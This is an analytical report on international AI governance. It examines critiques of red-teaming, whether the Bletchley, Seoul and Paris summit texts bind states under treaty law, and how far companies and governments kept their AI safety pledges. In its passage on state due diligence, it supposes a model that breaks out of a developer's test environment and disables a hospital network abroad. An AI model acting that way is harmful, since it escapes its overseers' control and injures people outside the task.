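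More practice has not produced an agreed definition of red-teaming. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, praised the greater rigour of the 2024 DEF CON event but found that the field still had no consensus on how to do red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on technical weaknesses in models. It says red-teaming began as a broader exercise in critical thinking, in which people questioned whether a whole plan would work. On this view, testers of a medical chatbot should also ask whether a hospital ought to use it and what staff will do when it is wrong.

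*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by the American research institute Data & Society, recommends public participation as a way to make people more aware of how AI systems might fail and to give priority to communities' own concerns. But an event can achieve both aims without making a model safer, since the developer may have no obligation to fix anything, even if it gets good publicity from the event.

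Practitioners have responded by claiming less for the method. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) draws on Microsoft's experience to argue that red-teaming differs from safety benchmarking and that human judgement remains essential to it. A benchmark measures how often a known problem occurs, while a red-teamer looks for problems nobody has thought to measure. Another lesson is that AI safety and security will never be "solved". This is a good defence of red-teaming as one method among several, but it also supports the critics' main point, because a company cannot cite a successful exercise as proof that its model is safe.

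Chowdhury defends public events differently, arguing that they bring in a wider range of people than a professional red team. Singapore's results support this, because a team of English-speaking specialists would have struggled to recognise many of the biases that the linguists and sociologists found.

The criticism therefore applies more strongly to promises of red-teaming than to the better events. At DEF CON 32, the organisers gave participants criteria for reports, a panel to judge them and a document that their reports could change. Many participants still struggled to understand what counted as an acceptable report, and the panel adjusted its criteria during the first day. Feffer and Sinha propose a bank of questions to help organisers settle such matters in advance. A government that wanted to require red-teaming could ask companies to publish their answers, so that the public could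 tell whether a company had spent an afternoon typing prompts or a month on specialist testing.

### Which results reached the rules

The network of institutes provides the clearest example of tests leading to written guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first best practice document, explains how to choose a test, keep results comparable and get the best performance out of a model. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document also covers test settings, scoring, records and common coding errors. Differences in these areas led to three different sets of scores in 2024. The document is aimed at independent evaluators and complements NIST's guidance, AI 800-2.

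The companies in the White House accord have to sign contracts with outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors could use the guide as a common method, but nothing in the accord's four layers requires them to.

The influence of DEF CON 31 is harder to establish. Two months later, Biden's executive order required developers of the most advanced models to run red-team tests. But seven companies had promised the White House external testing before the event, so the idea did not originate there, though the event may have made the requirement look more practical.

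| Result | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Large public test at DEF CON 31 | May have encouraged the testing duty in Biden's order | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| DEF CON 32 report on legal advice | The developer changed OLMo's model card | Applies to one model |
| Singapore's 2024 bias categories and data | IMDA planned new benchmarks, and India considered a similar exercise | No legal duty |
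| Singapore's 2026 findings on data leakage | IMDA called for extra safeguards in multilingual use | Recommendation |
| Differences between institutes' scores | The network wrote guidance on settings, scoring and records | Voluntary guidance |

The New Delhi companies promised to test models in more languages, which addresses the weakness that Singapore had documented a year earlier. This does not prove that the Singapore exercise led to the promise, which sets no minimum standard for any language.

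Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, has spread further than most of the findings. It provided the format for evidence at DEF CON 32, and the network used it in its joint tests. The second joint exercise went faster because everyone could read the same records. Software like this can create a common practice without negotiation, although developers can still use something else.

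At DEF CON 32, McGregor and colleagues called for a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for independent researchers who test models, even when the developer has no reporting programme. This proposal has made less progress in these forums. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House accord includes a safe harbor, so a researcher who tests a model uninvited and finds a dangerous flaw can't rely on either text for protection if the developer objects.

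## What can a non-binding agreement commit a state to?

A non-binding agreement can't by itself place a state under any legal duty, but it can commit a government politically. It may also acquire some legal weight indirectly, for example when a court has to decide whether a government should have foreseen a danger. The title of a text doesn't settle whether it is binding, since the minutes of a meeting once legally bound Bahrain.

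### The treaty test

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty can have any title. Even minutes or a press communiqué can be a treaty if the states meant the text to give them rights and duties under international law. Two cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, show how judges decide whether a text is a treaty.

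In the first case, *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf*, the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and issued an unsigned joint communiqué at a press conference. In it they said they had "decided" that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. When Greece took the case to the court alone the next year, Turkey replied that a communiqué was not an agreement under international law. The ICJ (1978) knew of no rule that would prevent a communiqué from being one. It held that the answer depended on the communiqué's actual wording and the circumstances in which the leaders had drawn it up.

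Greece lost on those grounds. Turkey had said for months that it would go to court only jointly, after the two countries had negotiated a special agreement defining the dispute. The prime ministers had also brought forward a meeting of experts on the seabed, which was hard to reconcile with an immediate and unqualified promise to go to court. The judges found, by 12 votes to 2, that they had no jurisdiction, because the prime ministers had not unconditionally accepted that one country could bring the case alone. The judges declined to rule on the communiqué's other effects, so the case does not show that it was legally worthless.

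In the second case, the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their talks on a dispute over islands, shoals and a sea boundary at a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990. They reaffirmed earlier commitments and gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to mediate, after which the parties could go to the ICJ. Qatar went to the court in July 1991. Bahrain's foreign minister objected that he had meant to record only a political understanding, and that Bahrain's constitution did not allow him to sign a treaty on territory with immediate effect.

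In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held by 15 votes to 1 that the minutes were binding because they listed commitments the ministers' governments had accepted and did not merely summarise a discussion. Qatar's six-month delay in applying to register the minutes with the UN did not change this.

"Intention" therefore has a narrow meaning in this test. The judges saw no need to ask what either minister had privately intended, because a minister who signs a list of commitments can't later claim it was only a political statement. A government that wants to avoid a legal duty has to make that clear in the text, or at least in how it negotiates.

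States usually show that an agreement is not legally binding by including a clause to that effect. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on such agreements. In *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau (2025) proposed that an express statement by all the parties should be enough to establish that an agreement is non-binding. The Commission's drafting committee preferred "normally sufficient" because the rest of a text can contradict the clause, for example by providing a procedure for settling disputes, as its chair, Fife (2026), explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. Some members also warned against assuming that a text without such a clause must be binding.

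### The Bletchley Declaration, line by line

The Bletchley Declaration has no such clause, so a lawyer has to work from its wording and circumstances. These are the lines that look most like promises:

| Wording | What a government would have to do | A legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely | Nothing specific, as the line doesn't name who must act | No, a shared opinion |
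| "countries should consider the importance of a pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | Think about it | No, advice |
| "we resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | Cooperate more, by an unstated amount, and act "as appropriate" | No, a statement of policy |
| Frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Nothing, as the line is about companies | No, and the companies are not parties |
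| "building respective risk-based policies across our countries" | Write its own policy, which may differ from everyone else's | No, each government decides |
| "we resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | Give support of any kind or size | No, a statement of policy |
| "We look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Nothing | No, a hope |

The argument that the declaration was a treaty would rest on the verb "resolve", which is weaker than the "decided" used by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers. They also named the court that would hear their case, yet their statement did not amount to the commitment Greece claimed. The Doha minutes were short, but they identified the mediator, the date mediation would end and the court that could then take over. None of the lines in the table is that specific.

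The circumstances also suggest that the declaration is not binding. The UK government published it as a "policy paper", with a list of the countries "represented" and no signatures. After *Aegean Sea*, neither fact is decisive. The lack of the usual treaty provisions on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal and disputes is stronger evidence. In its summary as chair, the UK government called the declaration "a landmark agreement", but it was describing "a shared consensus" on the opportunities and risks of AI and the need to work together, which states can reach without promising to do anything.

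No court has had to rule on the declaration, but under this test it is clearly non-binding. The Paris statement is an even clearer case, because EU governments approved it as a non-binding instrument.

### Promises that one government makes alone

A state can also bind itself without an agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to court over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president said at a press conference that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last, and the defence minister later said there would be none in 1975. In *Nuclear Tests*, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these and similar statements bound France, even though no other state had accepted them and France had refused to appear. The court reasoned that France had made the statements publicly, to the whole world, and had to assume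 that other states might rely on them.

The exact wording mattered here too. In an earlier note to New Zealand, France had written that the tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". The judges found that France's later statements did not include this qualification. They also held that France could not reconsider its promise whenever it liked.

In principle, a leader could create a legal duty in the same way at an AI summit. A president who announced to the world, without conditions, that the country would never let developers train a certain type of model might well bind the country. But judges interpret such statements restrictively when they limit a state's freedom of action, and summit language is full of qualifications such as "as appropriate", which weaken a commitment just as the phrase France dropped, "in the normal course of events", would have.

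The case was also unusual. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgments, argues that the court chose not to rule on whether the tests were illegal, and that nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable decision. Treating France's statements as binding let the judges end the case without such a ruling. Judges might be less willing to find a legal duty in a leader's speech if they did not need one to end a case.

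### Treaty interpretation and custom

A non-binding text can affect how lawyers read a binding one. If the parties to a treaty later agree on what one of its terms means, or consistently act on one reading, a court takes this into account. Fife reports that some members of the drafting committee stressed that an agreement need not be binding to count as such practice. A non-binding declaration made before the treaty is part of the background to the negotiations, which courts consult mainly to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity.

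If a future treaty applied to "frontier AI" without defining the term, lawyers could look for a definition in the Bletchley Declaration, though the duty would still come from the treaty. In the declaration, governments described frontier models as matching or exceeding "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Lawyers would have to argue about whether "today" meant November 2023 or the date of the dispute, which could decide whether the treaty covered hundreds of models or only a few.

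Customary law is a more ambitious route because it can bind states that never signed anything. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. Declarations can be evidence of that belief, but those from the AI summits provide very little. At Bletchley, the governments expected their approaches to differ. At New Delhi, they stressed that the measures they were noting were voluntary, which is evidence that they did not consider them legally required. There is also little state practice, since government institutes mostly test models with the developer's consent. The argument for a customary duty to test would be much stronger if most states with frontier developers made testing compulsory and said they owed this to other countries.

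### A state's duty over private developers

The most promising route for frontier AI is an older duty, called due diligence, that does not depend on any summit. A state must take reasonable care to stop people and companies on its territory from seriously harming other states. International law normally treats a private company's acts as those of its home state only if the state directs or controls them or adopts them as its own, but the duty of care applies even when the state has done none of these. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage in the United States caused by fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter.

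A state's legal responsibility often depends on what its government knew. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though they did not find that it had laid them.

Suppose a model breaks out of a developer's test environment and disables a hospital network in another country. The responsibility of the developer's home state would depend on whether its government knew, or should have known, about the danger and failed to take steps reasonably open to it. The company's location alone would not make the state responsible. A non-binding declaration could be useful evidence in such a dispute. A government that acknowledged the potential for "catastrophic" harm in 2023, and was "especially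 concerned" about cybersecurity, could hardly argue in 2026 that nobody had foreseen such an attack. The injured state might also cite warnings from the government's own testing institute, if it could obtain them.

This argument has limits. Due diligence requires a reasonable effort, so a government that made one would not be liable merely because it failed. States and lawyers also disagree about how far the duty applies to harm done through computer networks. The International Law Commission was still working on due diligence in 2026, according to the ICLRC's *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, an account by research assistants to one of the commission's members. The injured state would also need a court with jurisdiction, which depends on the other state's consent, as Greece discovered.

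### Why a company's signature creates no international duty

A company that signs a summit text takes on no duty under international law, because companies can't make treaties. States can make them with other "subjects of international law", but the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties 1969* explains that this means international organisations in particular. The ICJ considered a company's agreement with a state in 1952, after Iran nationalised its oil industry. Britain argued that the concession Iran had granted to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two governments, since it had settled a dispute between them. The judges ruled that it was a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that Britain was not a party to it.

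The drafting committee also deliberately excluded private entities from its work on non-binding agreements. The Seoul commitments, which only companies signed, therefore fall outside even the Commission's definition of a non-binding international agreement.

Including companies in a non-binding agreement between governments does not make it binding. In the statement on safety testing that the UK government issued at Bletchley, government leaders and executives of ten companies "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together. Neither the governments nor the companies owed the other anything in international law as a result. The White House accord is even further from a treaty, because the United States is the only state involved. A company may still be answerable for a false or broken promise, but only under national law, such as contract law or rules against misleading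 consumers.

### What a non-binding text can and can't do

Governments behave as if these texts matter. The United States and Britain would have had little reason to refuse to sign the Paris statement if signing had no consequences.

Signing a non-binding agreement creates expectations that make it harder for a government to back out. Other governments plan around the commitment, and journalists and opposition politicians can ask a minister why policy has changed. This pressure works only if outsiders can see the change. The Seoul ministers' plan for common risk thresholds was easy to drop because they had only expressed a hope. Breaking a promise to publish a particular document by a particular day would have been more embarrassing.

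A declaration can also be useful inside a government. Officials can cite their leader's public promise when they ask for money for a testing institute, and an agency can treat it as a reason to assign staff. A legislature can still refuse the money, but the network of government institutes developed this way, without a treaty. Fife adds that an agreement that isn't binding under international law can have binding effects under a participant's own law.

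The main weakness of a non-binding declaration is that a new government can drop it on its first day. A treaty binds the state, so a new government inherits it and has to follow the rules on withdrawal if it wants to leave. The UK government's page for the declaration, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), now has a notice saying that it dates from the "2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government". The notice is routine and has no legal effect, but both Britain and the United States had changed governments by the time they refused to sign in Paris.

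A declaration also cannot give anyone the right to inspect a data centre. Inspectors need either the developer's consent or powers under a law or treaty that applies where the data centre is located. The testing plan agreed at Bletchley gave governments no such powers, so a developer that refused to hand over its model would not break international law.

Domestic law creates a similar obstacle. If a country's secrecy laws forbid its institute to share test results abroad, a declaration doesn't change them. A treaty might not change them automatically either, but the state would be answerable to the other parties, since a state can't normally use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty. For example, Bahrain's appeal to its constitution did not release it from the Doha minutes.

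States that don't sign a declaration owe nothing under it. This is a weak reason to prefer a treaty, because a treaty doesn't normally bind outsiders either. If a country with a leading developer stays out, a binding text leaves the same gap as a voluntary one.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" and "non-binding" are crude categories, since two non-binding texts can differ greatly in what they require. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) compares international agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is how far the text legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority it gives a third party, such as a court or an international organisation, to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. Law is "hard" when all three are high, and becomes softer as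 any of them weakens.

A rough scoring of three AI instruments, with the Doha minutes for comparison, looks like this:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None | Low: no measurable act | None |
| Seoul company commitments | None | Medium: a framework by a set date, but each company chooses its thresholds | None: companies judge themselves |
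| Hiroshima code with OECD reporting | None | Medium: set questions every year, but broad actions | Low: OECD staff check that answers are complete and can remove an organisation from the list |
| Doha minutes, 1990 | High | Medium: the parties disputed who could bring the case | High: the ICJ could decide the dispute |

The three AI instruments all score zero on obligation, but some are weaker than others. An outsider can tell whether a company has published a framework or answered the OECD's questions, but nobody can measure whether a government has "intensified" its cooperation.

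The Doha minutes also show that delegation can make up for imprecise drafting. Bahrain and Qatar supplied different English translations and disagreed about whether one of them could go to court alone, but judges had the authority to decide what the ministers had agreed. Nobody has that authority over the Bletchley Declaration, so its vague lines stay vague. Governments could improve on this without a treaty, because only the obligation score requires a binding agreement. For example, they could ask an outside body to report publicly on whether each developer's thresholds are specific enough to test.

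### What should international lawyers do now?

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from technology companies' own leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The warnings strengthen the case for action. When the people building a technology describe its dangers in public, governments will find it harder to plead ignorance, which matters for due diligence. But the warnings don't show which rules would work or which states would accept them.

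*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) accepts that international governance of AI may be desirable but questions whether international law should provide it. An article published by Just Security, an online law and policy forum, argues instead that much of the law already exists, because most international rules are general enough to cover new technologies. Its example is the prohibition on the use of force, which the ICJ has applied to every kind of weapon.

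If that is right, lawyers can start by explaining how existing rules apply, without waiting for governments to negotiate new ones. Koh has helped to do this for cyberspace. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process after official groups working on cyberspace norms had, in his word, "stalemated". According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, they produced several statements on how international law applies to cyber operations in areas such as health care and elections. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement, and the group also plans to address AI.

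Such a statement has even less official standing than a summit declaration, because no government has agreed to it, but it could be more precise. For instance, lawyers could set out what a state must do once a developer on its territory reports that a model has broken into a foreign system, including whom the state must warn, how quickly, and whether it must stop further tests. If governments publicly accepted or rejected the lawyers' answer, that would be evidence of what they think the law requires, which the summits have not provided.

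## Have the promises been kept?

Companies have kept many of the promises that only required them to publish something, but there is much weaker evidence that they have kept the most demanding ones. On average, public evidence showed that companies had met about half of the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Of the 20 Seoul signatories, 12 have published a frontier safety framework, and several of those have since weakened their promises to stop. Governments set up the testing institutes they had announced but let their plan for common risk thresholds lapse.

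### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that made promises to the Biden White House in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately searched material the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

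The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The weakest category was the security of model weights, where the average was only 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero there, including Meta and Nvidia, and none scored more than two-thirds. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores work out to 17%.)

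A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, but the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, because the details could help a thief. Some companies did describe their security measures, though, so it is possible to disclose something safely.

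High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half didn't make models that produce either and got the points automatically. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute.

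Some promises were also too vague to score with much confidence. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies report their progress, for example after six months.

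### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a frontier safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from soon after the deadline, named 12 companies that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

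*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a civil society tracker that used a stricter test. Its organisers judged that six of the companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The two counts are compatible, since ten of the original 16 signatories were on METR's list and the organisers probably judged four of those frameworks incomplete.

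The number has not grown since. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the frameworks have changed, found 12 developers with one in September 2026. Eight of the 20 signatories had therefore missed a clear deadline by about 19 months. Some of them could argue that they no longer train frontier models, but missing the deadline has had no obvious consequences. Mistral AI, for example, was among the companies at the G7 leaders' lunch in Évian in June 2026.

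### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a document is only part of the Seoul promise, because the framework also has to include risk thresholds and explain when the company would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
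| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

By METR's count, only six companies had thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR recorded whether each element was present but did not assess its quality.

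In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the contents of the same companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more weight to the criteria they considered most important, and scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

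The scores measure companies' frameworks against a deliberately ambitious standard that the Seoul commitments don't require them to meet, so they don't mean that companies kept only 18% of their promises. A more useful comparison is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The typical framework therefore falls far short of what other AI companies have already put in writing.

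Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that information, an outsider can't judge whether a threshold is too high. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their own rules.

Stelling and colleagues graded only the text, so a company could score well with an excellent document it ignored, or badly if it had good practices but a thin document. They also had to use their own judgement, although they published their reasons for every score. All but one of the team worked at SaferAI when the study came out, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. They disclosed this in the paper.

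xAI's framework is one example of how a threshold can fail in practice. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. xAI could say that it had never adopted the draft, but a threshold doesn't restrain a developer that drops it after a model exceeds it.

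### How the frameworks have changed

Zhu followed individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. About 300 commitments changed meaningfully, and in 75% of those cases the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, the commitments that were weakened, removed or moved make up just under half of all the changes. The study counts every commitment equally, so removing a promise to stop training a model has the same weight as removing a minor procedure.

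The Seoul signatories promised to publish changes to their approach and explain the reasons. Zhu tested whether a reader could identify each change from a company's own account of a revision, without comparing versions line by line. The reader would miss 64% of the changes on a strict standard and 30% on a lenient one, which accepts an account that mentions the general type of commitment. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to give reasons.

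Google DeepMind made one threshold in its framework less specific, though it announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. The earlier version covered models that sped up AI research substantially compared with 2020–2024, for example by doubling its pace. The new version compares the pace only with "historical rates" and omits the doubling.

Zhu draws no conclusion about whether companies meant to hide anything. The study's main weakness is that no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did much of the coding and checking, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had fully or only partly identified a change, so the gap between 64% and 30% is a fair indication of the uncertainty.

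### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House a report for every major release that advanced the state of the art. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the company had tested the model but considered the release "experimental", and would publish the results at the full launch. By then Google had already made the model available to all its free users, according to TIME.

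The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It had only a short section on safety tests, and Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". On 28 April Google published a 17-page update with detailed results. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.

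In August, 60 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures signed the campaign group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. Three more have since signed. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model and say when they tested it.

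Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had given the British institute access only after the release.

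The legislators had a good case on outside testing. Google had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders were involved, but took five months to name them. Their case on timing is less clear, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a model and require outside testing only "as appropriate". The letter also leaves out the 28 April update, which answered part of the complaint. But the public got the update's results more than a month after the model became available, too late to question the decision to release it.

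Other developers have used similar gaps in the wording. OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025 but published its safety report 22 days late. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying this was "not a frontier model". A company can easily avoid pledges that apply when it "deploys" a "frontier" model if it decides what both words mean.

### Anthropic's stopping rule

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of the actions in these frameworks as "if-then commitments", which require a developer to act if a model reaches a certain capability. A developer can't break such a promise until a model reaches that capability, but can change the promise before then.

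Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained the best-known promise of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

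Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. It now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Zhu notes that the company explained at length why it had loosened the commitments it had made on its own.

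The case for the change is that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In the employee's view, critics were wrong to treat the policy as permanent.

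But a promise to stop matters most when competitors are not stopping, and the Seoul commitments make no exception for this. If every company makes its pause depend on the others, none has to pause first. An expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that some of these companies had cited competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

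Anthropic changed its rule openly, which the Seoul text permits. The revision alone does not show that the company trained a model that the old rule would have stopped. But Anthropic's explanation of the changes was incomplete. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in version 3.0, and a reader could not have identified 58 of them from Anthropic's account on the strict standard, or 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic didn't mention that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

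### Did signing make a difference?

A company that publishes a framework after promising one has kept its word, but it might have published the framework anyway. To show that the pledge mattered, researchers would need to know what the company would have done without it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), so the summit clearly didn't prompt those frameworks. The later ones are better evidence of its effect. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had published a framework by September 2024, compared with the 12 on METR's list soon after the Paris deadline. xAI's draft was dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The deadline probably influenced at least when these companies published, though they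 also had other reasons to publish, such as new laws and pressure from customers.

The White House scores also can't show whether signing changed what companies did, because every company in the study had signed and there was no comparison group. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments.

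The Future of Life Institute's index includes two companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. The index does not measure whether companies keep their promises, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Published framework | Safety Index score (maximum 4.3) | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues |
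|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | Yes | No | 0.88 (D-) | Not graded |
| Alibaba | No | No | 0.87 (D-) | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 (F) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 (F) | Not graded |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | 0.33 (F) | Not graded |

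The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but four companies account for the whole difference. Two signatories, xAI and Mistral AI, scored below Alibaba. Z.ai and Alibaba make the most informative comparison because both are Chinese and face similar domestic rules. Only Z.ai signed, yet their scores are almost identical and neither has published a framework. The panel thought both companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. Two non-signatories are too few to prove that signing had no effect, but the index shows little sign that signing alone improves a company's practices.

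The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in February 2026, and its president, Max Tegmark, has criticised American companies for lobbying against binding safety standards, according to The American Bazaar. The institute's staff did not award the grades, but the panel it assembled includes outspoken critics of the industry, and a different panel might have been more generous. The ranking of the top two companies is easier to trust than the grades, because Anthropic and OpenAI also took the first two places in the studies by Wang and Stelling, which used different methods.

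### Have governments kept their promises?

Governments have had much less scrutiny than companies. Their record on the main summit promises is mixed:

| Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 (Bletchley) | Britain and South Korea held the Seoul summit | Met |
| Support further scientific reports (Seoul) | Full reports came out in 2025 and 2026 | Met |
| Link the new safety institutes (Seoul) | The network began work in November 2024 and now has ten members | Met, though "safety" has gone from its name |
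| Ensure outside testing before and after release (Bletchley) | The British and American institutes test some models, with the developers' consent | Partly met |
| Share test results with other countries (Bletchley) | The institutes have published joint tests, the first two on models that were already public | Partly met |
| Develop proposals for common risk thresholds before the Paris summit (Seoul) | The Paris statement did not mention thresholds | Abandoned without explanation |
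| Start a UN dialogue on AI governance (Paris) | The first session took place in July 2026 | Met |
| Support a network of safety research (Bletchley) | The declaration set no amount of money and no date | Impossible to check |

Governments were best at keeping promises to set up a body, publish a report or hold a meeting. They could do these things without deciding which models were too dangerous to release. To set common thresholds, they would have had to decide that and explain what they would do about a company that crossed one.

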